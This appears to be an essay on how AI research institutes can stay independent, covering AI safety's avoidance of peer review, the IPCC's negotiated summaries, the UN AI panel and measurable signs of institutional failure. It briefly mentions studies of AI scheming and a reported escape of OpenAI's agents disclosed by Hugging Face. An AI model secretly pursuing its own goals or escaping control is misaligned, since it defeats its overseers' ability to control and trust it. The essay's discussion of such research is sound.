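Many AI safety researchers skip formal peer review. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that trains, funds and publishes people largely within its own community. Researchers post papers on preprint servers, which do not require peer review, or on the internet forum LessWrong. The AI Alignment Forum is more selective and admits only authors whom existing members trust; working in the field professionally is not enough. One funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had spent more than $205 million on advanced AI since January 2024. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

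A community like this may accept weak evidence for conclusions it already believes. Transformer quotes researchers who see this danger in studies of *scheming*, in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own. They compare these studies to ape language research from about 50 years ago, which had similar failings. They also point out that a small, overlapping group of people writes most of the papers claiming to find scheming. They want stronger evidence because they take the risk seriously.

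The usual reply is that journals and conferences are too slow. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a very long time in AI. Formal review in computer science is also often poor. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough have used ChatGPT to review papers that a major conference has condemned the practice. Most other machine learning researchers also use preprints, and the safety forums sometimes provide faster and more detailed criticism than a journal.

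Delays in peer review are a good reason to publish first, but not to avoid review altogether. A warning about a model that goes on sale next week can't wait three months, but a general claim that AI systems tend to scheme usually can. Lack of time also only partly explains why safety researchers avoid review. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave him three reasons for avoiding the usual venues: they were busy and nobody wanted to do it, they didn't know how to write such papers, and the people they wanted to reach already worked with them. In giving the last reason, they conceded their critics' main point.

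An institute can publish a report at once, label it as unreviewed, and pay two experts to review it within 30 days. At least one should come from outside the AI safety community and share no funder with the institute. At $2,000 a review, reviewing 30 reports a year would cost $120,000, or 1 per cent of a $12 million budget. The institute should publish the reviews beside the report, even when they are embarrassing.

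Another reason companies need outside reviewers is that outsiders are more likely than employees to apply the same standard of evidence to claims about AI's benefits and its downsides. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company demanded much less evidence for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

### Whether independence makes research irrelevant

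Reviewers may approve of a report that no government ever uses. Some people therefore argue that scientists should accept more political involvement, because politicians ignore research they had no part in. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says that governments damage the science's credibility when they get too involved, but that scientists may become irrelevant if they isolate themselves.

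The usual model for political involvement is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarises climate research for governments. Scientists write its long reports. Governments comment on the drafts and then negotiate the short Summary for Policymakers line by line until they all agree. According to an interview published by SpaceDaily, governments have failed only once, in 1995, to approve a summary at the planned session.

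This process gives the summary unusual authority, because no government can easily dismiss a text it approved. In 1990 the panel said it was uncertain whether human activity was warming the atmosphere, but by 2021 governments had agreed to call it "unequivocal" that it was.

They also use the process to protect their interests. Hai (2025), in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*, recounts that countries that produce fossil fuels got references to phasing out those fuels removed from a summary in the panel's latest round of reports. In December 2023 the United Arab Emirates, which was presiding over the UN climate talks, claimed there was "no science" behind demands for a phase-out. It could say so partly because the panel's report hardly mentioned a phase-out.

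Hai studied negotiations over 574 statements in six summaries and recorded which countries objected to the scientists' wording and which defended it. He found that large polluters argued more often with one another, about who should bear the cost, than with the countries most at risk from climate change. A country's general attitude to the American-led world order explained 48 per cent of the variation in its position, and its emissions explained 13 per cent.

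The pattern depended partly on scientific uncertainty, which made it easier for the large polluters to agree with one another and so weaken the case for action together. Hai calls this result suggestive. If it also holds for AI, where the science is much less settled, the United States and China might find it quite easy to agree on a vague summary of the dangers.

Political involvement hasn't ensured action on the climate either. Bremer and Wagner write in *A Model at its Limits* that many people inside and outside the panel see a persistent gap between its huge scientific effort and meaningful political action. Similarly, RAND worked closely with the Pentagon on Vietnam but could not get officials to act on unwelcome findings. Both cases suggest that working closely with government helps researchers get a hearing but does much less to change decisions that officials have strong reasons to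 keep.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, established in August 2025, is testing a different arrangement, in which member states appoint its members from a list that the Secretary-General proposes. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* criticizes the panel because outsiders cannot tell whether governments may also filter its reports. The panel can at least work quickly. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, on 21 September 2026 it published a brief on the escape of OpenAI's agents, about two months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

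Researchers could also organise a consensus themselves. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, lead this work, drawing on lessons from the climate panel. Governments would have no say in the wording, but they also would not have to respond to the result.

Researchers can make their work useful without letting officials edit it. United Nations University (2025) recommends that scientific panels stay independent and avoid prescribing policy, while ensuring their results apply directly to the decisions governments face. An AI institute could ask ministers which decisions they expect to make in the next year and publish relevant reports in time to inform them. This would let ministers influence which questions the institute studies without giving them control over its findings. If they also want a negotiated summary, the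 institute should publish the scientists' version first and mark every sentence that a government changed.

The climate panel has one safeguard that AI institutes could easily copy. An independent organisation reports in the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin* which countries tried to change the wording and which opposed them. Governments can still weaken a sentence, but readers can usually find out which ones did. Hai's study depended on these reports.

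### Signs of protection and signs of failure

Outsiders can check several things that should differ between a well-protected institute and one that uses its independence to avoid criticism, though they can't see whether researchers feel free to report what they find.

| Sign | What it suggests | How to measure it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute publishes findings against its funders' interests | Protection works | The share of finished reports on a funder's products or policies that contain a serious criticism and appear in full | The institute can add trivial criticisms |
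| Unwelcome reports appear as quickly as welcome ones | Protection works | The median number of days from finished report to publication, for each group | A few unusual reports can distort the figure |
| Dismissals come with explanations | Protection works | The share of dismissals for which an outside reviewer has seen written reasons | Privacy law may keep the reasons from the public |
| Errors stay uncorrected | Independence hides failure | The number of days from a credible complaint to a correction or a reasoned reply | A count of zero errors may mean that nobody is looking |
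| External reviews are late | Independence hides failure | The number of days past the date in the founding document | A punctual review by friends is worth little |
| Funding is undisclosed | Independence hides failure | The share of income from sources that the institute does not name | A named donor may be passing on another's money |

Suppose an institute's median time to publish was 20 working days for 14 welcome reports and 55 for five unwelcome ones. The difference might be legitimate, because alarming results often need more checking and contain more details that could help attackers. With only five unwelcome reports, a reviewer can read every file and find out what caused each delay. Whoever sorts the reports into welcome and unwelcome should not know how long each took, because that could bias the sorting.

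The board should publish these figures every year. Before seeing them, it should decide what will trigger an investigation, such as a review that is six months late or a gap of more than 20 working days between the two groups of reports. Administrators who set the limits after seeing the figures can choose limits they have already met.
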